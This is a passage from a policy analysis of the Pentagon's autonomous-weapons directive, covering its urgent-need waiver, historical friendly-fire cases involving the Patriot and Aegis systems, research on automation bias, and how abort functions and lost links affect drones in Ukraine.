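The defensive exemptions rest on a reasonable exchange. A gun that protects a ship from missiles does not need approval from three senior officials, but someone must be able to switch it off. The urgent-need waiver does not impose a comparable condition.

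### The wording of the waiver

Under Paragraph 4.2, any of the four officials who take part in the review may ask the Deputy Secretary, in cases of urgent military need, to waive "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c". Paragraph 1.2.c requires the approvals, and Section 4 ("this section") contains the two lists of checks. The Deputy Secretary can waive either approval or both. A commander at the front can't apply directly and has to persuade one of the four officials to ask.

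The directive does not define "urgent military need". It sets no maximum length for a waiver and requires no conditions, such as a shorter timer or an operator on watch. It also does not require officials to review the weapon after the emergency has passed.

The Department of Defense worded the waiver more narrowly in 2012, requiring an "urgent military operational need". The 2023 text drops "operational", so an official could more easily argue that keeping up with China's drone production is urgent even if no American unit is under fire. The 2012 text also joined the three officials it named with "and", so a strict reader could have insisted that all three make the request together. The 2023 text uses "or", so a request from one official is enough.

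The most important change is that the 2023 waiver no longer excludes legal review. In 2012 the Deputy Secretary could waive everything on the two lists "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". Taken alone, the 2023 waiver would let the Pentagon field an autonomous weapon without a legal review.

But Paragraph 2.9.c closes most of this gap. It requires the services to conduct a legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph, so the weapon still needs a review. The waiver does remove the senior officials' duty to verify that the review is complete and the requirement that the Pentagon's General Counsel help coordinate it. The drafters may have dropped the exception because they thought it unnecessary, though keeping it would have added only ten words and avoided some doubt.

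### What stays in force

The waiver leaves most of the directive in force. A drone fielded under a waiver must still meet the general design policy in paragraph 1.2.a, which contains the stop-or-ask rule and requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It must also go through the realistic testing in Section 3, which applies "regardless of the acquisition pathway". The service must certify that operators have the training to use it. Under paragraph 2.12, commanders must follow the law of war and use the weapon in ways consistent with its design and testing.

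The Army breaks the directive if it fields a drone without a working time limit, even under a waiver. A weapon fielded under a waiver is therefore still subject to rules and is restrained by more than its own software.

An urgent-need waiver removes the requirement that senior officials outside the program review the weapon. The service that wants the weapon also decides whether it complies. One outside check may remain, because the Pentagon's chief weapons tester approves the operational test plans of major programs and of others under that office's oversight. But a cheap drone that a service buys in a hurry may not fall into either group.

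One requirement of the senior review has no close equivalent elsewhere in the directive. Before development, officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use, including its target-selection logic, account for risks to non-targets. The services' general duty to minimize unintended engagements covers some of the same ground, but only the senior review requires anyone to examine the selection logic together with the plan for using the weapon. Both need to be considered because a weapon's risk to non-targets depends partly on where it is used.

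A waiver also leaves the weapon's permitted use undefined. A senior approval covers particular missions, places, targets and software, and a substantial change to any of them requires a new review. For example, if officials approve a drone for hunting launchers in open desert, the Army needs a new review before using it in a city. If the Deputy Secretary had waived the original review, there would be no approved use to compare the new one with, and the rule about substantial changes is in the section that the waiver sets aside. The Deputy Secretary could write limits into the waiver, but does not have to.

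The drafting also leaves unclear whether commanders may use a waived weapon. Paragraph 2.12.c forbids them to use a non-exempt autonomous weapon "without specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c". A waived weapon has no such approval, and the waiver does not mention paragraph 2.12.c. Taken literally, the rules would let the Pentagon build and field the weapon but forbid any commander to fire it. The drafters can't have meant this, since it would make the waiver pointless, and a Pentagon lawyer would presumably treat the waiver as a substitute for the approval. Still, it would be sensible to state this in each waiver.

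### One drone by three routes

Suppose a small armed drone can fly for forty minutes and can recognize both missile launchers and other drones. Its designers give it a twenty-minute countdown, after which it disarms. Later a programmer introduces a fault that restarts the countdown whenever a dip in power restarts the drone's computer. A drone that takes off at 14:00 and restarts at 14:15 will keep searching for targets until 14:35 instead of disarming at 14:20.

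The Army wants the drone to hunt launchers by itself, beyond radio range. On the ordinary route, three officials approve a design with a twenty-minute limit before development begins. The fault does not exist at that point, so the testers have the first chance to find it. The officials have another chance before fielding, if one of them asks how the countdown behaved in trials and learns that nobody interrupted the power.

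On the exempt route, the Army uses the same drone to guard a base by ramming incoming attack drones, and an operator can call it off. No senior official examines the drone. If the testers miss the fault, the operator may notice at 14:25 that a drone is still searching for targets and order it down.

In the waiver scenario, a war has begun and the Army needs the launcher-hunting version within weeks, so the Deputy Secretary waives both approvals. The Army's testers have less time and miss the fault. At 14:25, the drone dives at a launcher parked beside a column of refugees. The stop-or-ask rule is still in force and the drone violates it, but no senior official has checked the drone and no operator can reach it.

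| | Ordinary route | Exempt route | Waived route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | Hunts launchers | Defends a base against drones | Hunts launchers |
| Stop-or-ask rule applies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs testing and a legal review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs senior approval | Yes, twice | No | No |
| An operator must be able to stop it | No | Yes | No |
| Who may catch the fault | Testers, then senior officials | Testers, then the operator | Testers |

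The waiver removes the review in which officials might have refused to approve the launcher-hunting drone without an override. The directive itself doesn't require an override for this drone, even on the ordinary route. The ordinary review might still miss the timing fault, because the list officials check before fielding doesn't mention timing and they would have to think of it themselves.

### The case for fielding first

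The argument for waivers is that delay also kills people. Soldiers under attack need a weapon immediately, and a review that finishes after the battle protects nobody. Officials who delay a weapon rarely see the casualties it would have prevented, but everyone hears about a weapon that goes wrong, so officials who exercise ordinary caution may act too slowly.

In a memorandum of September 28, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials who review or approve counter-drone requests to treat any delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He wants to speed up permission to use radio frequencies, safety reviews, and the approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. For systems that have passed their tests, he wants those network approvals to take days or weeks instead of months.

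A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated November 5, requires senior officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This is a sensible way to make the risks of delay visible. But the memorandum, as Vincent describes it, requires no similar record when an official approves a bad weapon too quickly, and people tend to avoid whatever goes on their record.

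Whether speed is worth the risk depends on how many people an undetected flaw could kill. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a week at a base, and a new interceptor would halve the losses. A twelve-week review would then lead to twelve more deaths. If the review has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw, it saves lives overall only if that flaw would have killed more than 120 people (12 divided by 0.10). A small interceptor over a remote outpost is unlikely to kill that many. One shot from an interceptor that mistakes an airliner for a drone could, and so could a thousand launcher-hunting drones with the same faulty countdown.

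Counter-drone weapons are the most persuasive case for speed, but they need the waiver least because many already fall under the exemption for supervised defenses and others are semi-autonomous. Vincent's articles do not mention Directive 3000.09. A waiver would matter for an unsupervised interceptor. It might also matter at an unstaffed site, such as a remote radar station, because the exemption for fixed defenses covers only staffed installations.

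The November memorandum keeps legal reviews but changes their route to the General Counsel's office. The services must now send completed reviews through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The task force's job is to get weapons out faster. The memorandum also drops a sentence under which the deputy would have helped coordinate a "fielding review". Vincent quotes a footnote that explains the new version as removing references to the deputy's post, so this may be only tidying up.

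A quicker review would also weaken the case for waiving it. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive left unclear whom a program should approach to start a review, and that the 2023 version supplied the "mechanics". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new version would act as a green light for project managers, since they would now know which criteria to satisfy. If the working group could complete a drone's review in three weeks, few emergencies would justify skipping it. But the directive sets no deadline for the review, and the Pentagon has not disclosed how long one takes.

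### What the critics fear

Human Rights Watch lists the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes", and wants the Pentagon to limit its use and make the reviews transparent. Its most serious point is that the waiver can apply to weapons that target people. None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers these, so they need senior approval unless the Deputy Secretary waives it.

In June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised more practical worries in a letter to Hegseth about the rapid rewrite of the directive that the White House had ordered a week earlier. The letter was not about the waiver, but he objected to fielding weapons before anyone has examined them properly. His objections apply at least as well to a waiver, which skips the senior review.

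Gallego warned of friendly fire and of harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Either could lead a host government to restrict or withdraw US access to bases and airspace. He argued that an enemy would know this and might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into causing such an incident. His six questions to Hegseth included whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

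The point about bases is the strongest because it covers harm beyond the people a flawed weapon kills, which was the only harm counted in the interceptor example. If a stray drone hits a village and the host government closes the airfield, every unit that depended on the airfield loses it, including units that never requested the drone. The point about manipulation also matters, since a flaw is more likely to cause harm when an enemy is looking for it. The letter gives no example of an enemy manipulating an autonomous weapon, so this remains a forecast, but the directive lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

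A waiver could meet many of these objections if it had an expiry date and a narrow mission. The directive neither prevents nor requires such limits. The Deputy Secretary could let the Army use the launcher-hunting drone for sixty days, in one unpopulated valley, while the officials carried out the review they had skipped. Soldiers would get the weapon at once, and there would be less time in which the countdown fault could hurt anyone.

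### Whether anyone has used it

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need the review, or that one had but the Deputy Secretary had waived the requirement.

Since the 2023 revision, the Pentagon has disclosed less. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. One senior official said in August 2023 that the department had started the review process but that the details were classified. This suggests that at least one weapon was under review by then, although the official may have meant only that the new process was in place.

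The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security found no reports that US forces had deployed fully autonomous weapons for offense, and no direct statement that they had not. No waiver appears to have become public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has used the waiver power in secret or left it unused for fourteen years.

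The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Section 1066* now requires a regular report to Congress listing the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or rejected, those it is still reviewing, and those for which it has waived the review. The report must also give the dates of any waivers, as DefenseScoop (2024) noted. The first was due at the end of 2025, and the requirement lasts until the end of 2029.

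A year could pass between a waiver and the next report, so Congress enacted a faster rule in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section also requires the regular reports to cover legal reviews.

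The rule applies to "any successor directive", so it would still hold if the Pentagon reissued the policy under another number. The Pentagon could avoid the rule by abolishing the senior review, since there would then be nothing to waive, but it would have to tell Congress about that change too.

Under the 30-day rule, the Army could legally receive the waiver on the first of the month, use up its whole stock of drones by the twentieth, and notify Congress on the thirtieth. The Army doesn't have to explain in the notice how the weapon meets the stop-or-ask rule or whether an operator can stop it, so the committees would have to ask. The 30-day rule also covers only waivers, so it doesn't apply when a program wrongly classifies its drone as semi-autonomous or defensive, even though the drone then skips the same senior review.

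Congress may also change the waiver. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), on which the Senate committee based its June draft of the defense bill, would put requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons into the US Code. If a statute requires the review and doesn't provide for a waiver, the Deputy Secretary could not use a Pentagon directive to set the review aside. If the statute instead adopts the whole existing process, it might keep the waiver.

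In the House, Tokuda's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* proposed a stricter kind of waiver for a different rule, one that would require human approval whenever a member of the armed forces operates a weapon. The Secretary could waive that rule only by submitting a report to the defense committees that describes the scenario in which the waiver would apply. On the natural reading, the report has to come first, so Congress would know what the Pentagon planned to do before the weapon was in use.

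## Whether a supervising human can act in time

Supervised defensive weapons can skip the Pentagon's senior review, which leaves an operator who can switch them off as the main safeguard. This works only if the operator notices a mistake and acts before the weapon fires. Some of the best evidence on whether operators can do so comes from the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries with crews at the controls destroyed two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

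### Two friendly jets in 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that an operator can also abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of how its crews performed in Iraq.

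On the night of March 22, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The object was a British Tornado jet descending toward its base in Kuwait. The crew queried it with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that prompts friendly aircraft to reply automatically, and got no answer. The crew then fired, killing both airmen on board.

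The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track appeared and when the computer labeled it a missile.

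According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, so saving the Tornado did not require anyone to stop an automatic launch. Waiting would probably have been enough, because the computer would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The battery crew's checks could not reveal the mistake. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models worldwide, not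 just those Iraq was likely to have. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, apparently to give commanders a second look. On April 2, Patriot radars reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

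In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because of a precaution against hasty shots, the order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the nonexistent missile, but found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

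Central Command's version differs from Hawley's on whether the director meant to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command center each mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident because the others agreed, before the center ordered two launches. Hawley's version should be taken seriously because his team read the investigators' documents and interviewed people who knew the system, though it also suits the argument he had been making against automatic mode since 1992. The F/A-18 is another case of people approving a wrong target if Central Command is right, but if Hawley is right, the director had not decided to shoot and had no usable chance to veto the launch.

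An Army board thought there was enough evidence at the time to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged a jet. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### Why rare errors fooled the crews

The Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. A crew that stopped every launch it felt unsure about would have given up some of that protection.

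Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Suppose the computer recognizes every real missile and mislabels only one friendly flight in 10,000. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. If it mislabels one flight in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, and more than four out of five alarms would be false. These error rates are invented, and a real flight might pass several batteries, each of which could mislabel it. But the example shows that even if a system correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights, its crew could be wrong to believe most of its warnings.

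The Army already knew from earlier exercises that the Patriot positively identified too few aircraft, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing recommended operating the system manually and making "every effort" to avoid having batteries work alone.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, went further and took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. They now needed Air Force approval for each shot, and getting it often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this in effect removed the Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived, so the coalition never found out what harm the extra control would have done. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in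 2017.

### Minutes to decide on Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system could automate much of an attack, but people identified the target and the captain decided to fire. They had far more time than the Patriot crews. The captain made that decision about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft was a possible threat, according to the official report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

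During those minutes, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots made the ship heel. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used, and it did not answer radio warnings. The crew had picked up a signal that it associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a different aircraft, and labeled the airliner an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat information center challenged the label, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

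A crew member began reporting that the airliner was descending, as an attacking jet might, although it was climbing and the Aegis data were accurate. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, thought the altitude error was unlikely to have been decisive, given everything else that looked threatening.

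*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the display, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on a scratch pad. An engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and lost. By some accounts, Aegis had also reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy plane that was landing elsewhere, so a crew member who asked about that number got the wrong aircraft's data. The Chairman's recommendations partly support this view, since he asked the Navy to look into marking aircraft as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

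The Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their computers. Training people to be more skeptical of machines might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have corrected the Vincennes crew's error, which was to misread accurate computer data on whether the airliner was climbing or descending.

### Experiments on monitoring and trust

The Army general who asked for Hawley's study described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have studied this kind of boredom since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the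 first half hour.

Reliable automation makes it harder for a supervisor to catch failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 volunteers a simulated flight task in which they steered, managed fuel and had to catch any engine fault that an automatic monitoring system missed. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the engine gauges to watch did much better, so divided attention was a large part of the problem.

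Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem the machine has not flagged. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that pointed out events. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, most users did it anyway.

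*Overtrust in AI Recommendations about Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes a newer experiment that comes closer to a decision to kill. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one image again without its mark and chose whether to fire a drone's missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their choice 58 percent of the time in a laboratory version and 67 percent in an online version, and their accuracy fell substantially. The robot's responses gave no information about the target, but participants had seen the images so briefly that it was reasonable to doubt themselves. An operator glancing at a blurry video feed may have similar reason for doubt.

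Driving studies have the best data on reaction time. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when asked to do so with no emergency. *"Take over!"* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) compared drivers who had 5 seconds before an obstacle with drivers who had 7. The drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions.

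Results from driving apply only in part to weapons. A driver who looks up sees the road directly, and braking is usually safe. A weapon's operator sees a symbol on a screen that may be wrong, and stopping the weapon may let a real missile through, so the operator probably takes longer to decide than a driver does. Carrying out the decision may be quicker, since the operator can keep a finger on the key that stops the weapon.

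The flight simulations are a closer match because people had to read instruments, but the participants were mostly novices with little practice. Military crews have more training, though Hawley's account of the Patriot crews gives little reason to think that training alone solves the problem. Newer software could also be harder to supervise. ARI argues that machine-learning systems fail without the warning signs that operators learned to recognize in older military software.

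### Pressing stop and judging whether to stop

Stopping an attack is easy for an operator who already knows that it must end. If headquarters announces a ceasefire, the operator of a circling drone only has to send the command, and a second or two may be enough. The task is much harder when the operator must first work out whether the object on the screen is a jet or a missile. Most of the evidence of failure comes from this harder task, so it does not show that operators cannot send a command once they know it is needed.

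That matters for ARI's proposed five-second minimum.

| Incident | Time to decide | What someone had to realize | Likely effect of a five-second minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado, 2003 | Less than 10 seconds, or about a minute | The computer had labeled a friendly jet as a missile | Little, since the crew probably had longer than that |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | In Hawley's version, that making a launcher ready would fire it | Possibly decisive, if the screen announced the coming launch |
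| Flight 655, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | The aircraft was a climbing airliner | None |

In Hawley's version of the F/A-18 case, the tactical director had not decided to shoot. A five-second countdown could have shown that the launcher was about to fire, and someone could have stopped it without identifying the target. A short window may do more to prevent launches that nobody intended than to correct bad judgments. But the director believed a ballistic missile was coming and might have let the countdown run. ARI's exemption for time-critical defense would probably cover this launch anyway.

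Extra time helps an operator correct a wrong symbol only if new information arrives during the pause. Another half minute might have saved the Tornado because the jet's flight path was about to change, which would have given the computer and the crew that information.

ARI goes further and argues that human supervision "collapses" under realistic conditions and turns into rubber-stamping. The experiments justify serious doubt about that kind of supervision, but they don't quite support so strong a claim, because Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers caught about a third of the failures even in the condition that made people most complacent. Catching a third of the mistakes a weapon would otherwise make is worthwhile, but it is far too few to justify skipping other checks because a person is watching.

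### What improves the odds

The best military figures on workload come from *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), in which 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. Their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Because the task was redirecting missiles, not stopping them, the study does not show that one person can safely supervise 12 of any weapon. A commander could still use the 70 percent figure as a rough warning when deciding how many drones to give one person.

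Earlier warnings also help, as they did for the drivers given 7 seconds instead of 5, but those times in a car do not translate directly to weapons.

Practice with a machine that makes mistakes also helps. For *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 participants to run a simulated process-control system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. They still did not check everything they should have, and the training did not reliably prevent people from following bad advice.

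The Army made similar changes to Patriot training after 2003. It added incidents like the two shootdowns, and instructors encouraged trainees to question the system's classification of a target and taught them how. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

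Hawley's team also ran a trial of more demanding training, in which expert operators coached soldiers from an active Patriot unit through repeated, purposeful practice. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls the results positive but gives no scores. Units could later get the trial's equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

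The clearest technical fix was a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the Patriot attacks a target. It replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case is right, the feature would have addressed the exact failure, because making a launcher ready would no longer have fired it. It would have helped much less in the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew did consent to that shot. The article contains no figures on how many wrong shots the feature has prevented.

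The Army also tried giving the decision to more people with better information about the airspace. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software together with a fire coordination center at battalion headquarters, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer make these decisions alone. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. His team had warned beforehand that the soldiers' training was behind schedule, so the test is weak evidence against the center itself, but better evidence that new software and an extra command post do not make up for an unprepared crew.

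Clearer displays probably help, and the missing altitude trend on the Vincennes is a good example of what to fix. But neither the Chairman's recommendation nor the engineer's earlier argument included a measurement of how many errors the change would prevent. A navy could measure this fairly cheaply by running the same scenario with and without a trend indicator.

Any such test has to surprise the crew. *Machine Failing* recounts that before the Vincennes incident, government auditors had found that Aegis crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of a simulated attack, for instance because other aircraft left the test area shortly before it began. A crew that knows when to pay attention has not shown that it can stay alert through an uneventful night. A better test would include a few false targets in many hours of routine watching, and would count both the wrong attacks that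 operators stopped and the right ones they stopped by mistake.

### Attacks that people did stop

Operators sometimes target the wrong aircraft but hold fire. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute, after its crew mistook them for cruise missiles. It hit one, and the crew ejected, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Business Insider reports that the ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft that night but did not fire.

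The missile aimed at the second jet passed close enough to shake it and then fell into the sea, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The miss saved the crew, but it counts as a successful override only if someone on the ship aborted the missile.

The Register (2004) quotes an anecdote from the Patriot's operations in which a technical representative from Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" If the story is accurate, the warning came from an outsider who knew the equipment well, not from the person assigned to supervise it. Hawley also mentions several anecdotal reports of friendly-fire "close calls" with the Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War.

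These cases are vague because a stopped attack leaves little evidence. A wrongly destroyed jet leads to wreckage, grieving families and an inquiry with legal powers, but when an operator holds fire, the aircraft flies home and its pilot may never learn of the danger. The operator may not know what the target was either, since one that disappears from the screen could have been a friendly jet, a real missile that missed, or a radar ghost. Reporting the event may also mean admitting that the crew nearly shot at its own side.

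Without this record, no one can calculate how often supervision works. Nine of the Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 were against real missiles and two were against friendly jets, but the number of wrong engagements that crews prevented is unknown. Their success rate at stopping wrong engagements would be zero if they prevented none and 90% if they prevented 18. The repository of near misses in the Senate committee's June draft could help supply this number if crews also report the targets they chose not to attack.

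## Whether stop commands and automatic stops work in the field

An operator who decides in time to stop an attack can do so only if the order reaches the weapon and the weapon can carry it out. If no order can get through, only an automatic stop built into the weapon can end the attack. Armed forces publish little about how often stop commands or automatic stops work. The best evidence on lost communication links comes from the war in Ukraine, and the best figures on automatic stops come from land mines and cluster bomblets.

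### Weapons that people can and cannot call off

The Switchblade, a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment, has an abort function. According to The National Interest's *Switchblade*, its operator can make it destroy itself without causing casualties, while most similar weapons detonate once they engage. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* reports instead that operators can call off the attack and recover the weapon if the target has gone. Self-destruction seems more likely, since the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) describes these weapons as ones that users do not expect to get back.

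AeroVironment's page on the larger model, *Switchblade 600*, advertises at least 40 minutes in the air and a dash speed of at least 160 kilometers per hour. At that speed, the munition covers its last kilometer in about 22 seconds. If an override takes 9 seconds in all, as in the earlier time budget, even a real abort function works only if the problem appears while the munition is more than 400 meters from the target.

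The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, has no abort function. Its gunner locks it onto a target before launch, and the missile then steers itself while the gunner takes cover. The flight lasts only seconds, so little can change before impact. However, Hawley writes that operators can abort another homing missile, the Patriot interceptor, in flight.

| Weapon | Can a person call it off after launch? | How late? | What happens if it finds no target in time? |
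| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switchblade | Yes, if the link works | Until the order can no longer arrive and take effect before impact | The operator can have it destroy itself, and the battery limits the flight |
| Javelin | No | The last chance is before launch | It already has a target, and a miss ends the flight within seconds |
| Patriot interceptor | Yes | No public figure | In 2003, one sent after a nonexistent missile hit a friendly jet |
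| Ukrainian attack drone with onboard guidance | Yes, if the link works | The pilot may have only small corrections left after locking on | If the link fails before it locks on, it may crash or drift |
| Gator, a US mine that aircraft scatter | No | The last chance is before release | It explodes after a preset time, and a battery that runs down is the backup |

The Gator mine, which nobody can call off, has the clearest automatic stop in the table. Public accounts of the Switchblade mostly describe the abort order, which requires a working link. A commander also needs to know what the munition does twenty minutes after launch if the link is dead and the battery has twenty minutes left.

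### How lost links changed the drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Jajcay, who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team, complained in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that jamming easily disrupted the drones. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeeded only 10 to 15 percent of the time (*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, 2025). Even with a working link, signals could lag by two to three seconds, which would use up at least a fifth of a ten-second time budget.

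CSIS writes in its 2026 paper on defining autonomy that most unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose their link. Link loss therefore works as a crude, unintended automatic stop. It usually ends the attack, but it is unsafe because the drone may come down with a live warhead.

Onboard guidance removes that accidental stop. The pilot finds and confirms a target, then locks the drone onto it, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself. CSIS reports that this raises the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled trial, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high success rates. A large improvement is still plausible, because the drone can still finish its attack if jamming cuts the link near the target.

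The same change weakens the override. Some systems lock on from a kilometer away. At an illustrative speed of 100 kilometers per hour, a drone would take 36 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for an ambulance to pull up beside the target. In one widely used system, the VGI-9, the pilot can still make small steering adjustments after locking on, if the link survives. CSIS also writes that Ukrainian practice lets operators override autonomous functions. But a pilot who can steer a drone toward a weaker part of a tank cannot necessarily disarm the drone, and if the link has failed, the pilot can neither steer nor disarm it.

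This technology has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Axe reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that AI guidance became common on short-range drones from 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026. Since the spring of 2026 the longer-range drones have hit Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Roads that far back may also carry civilian traffic.

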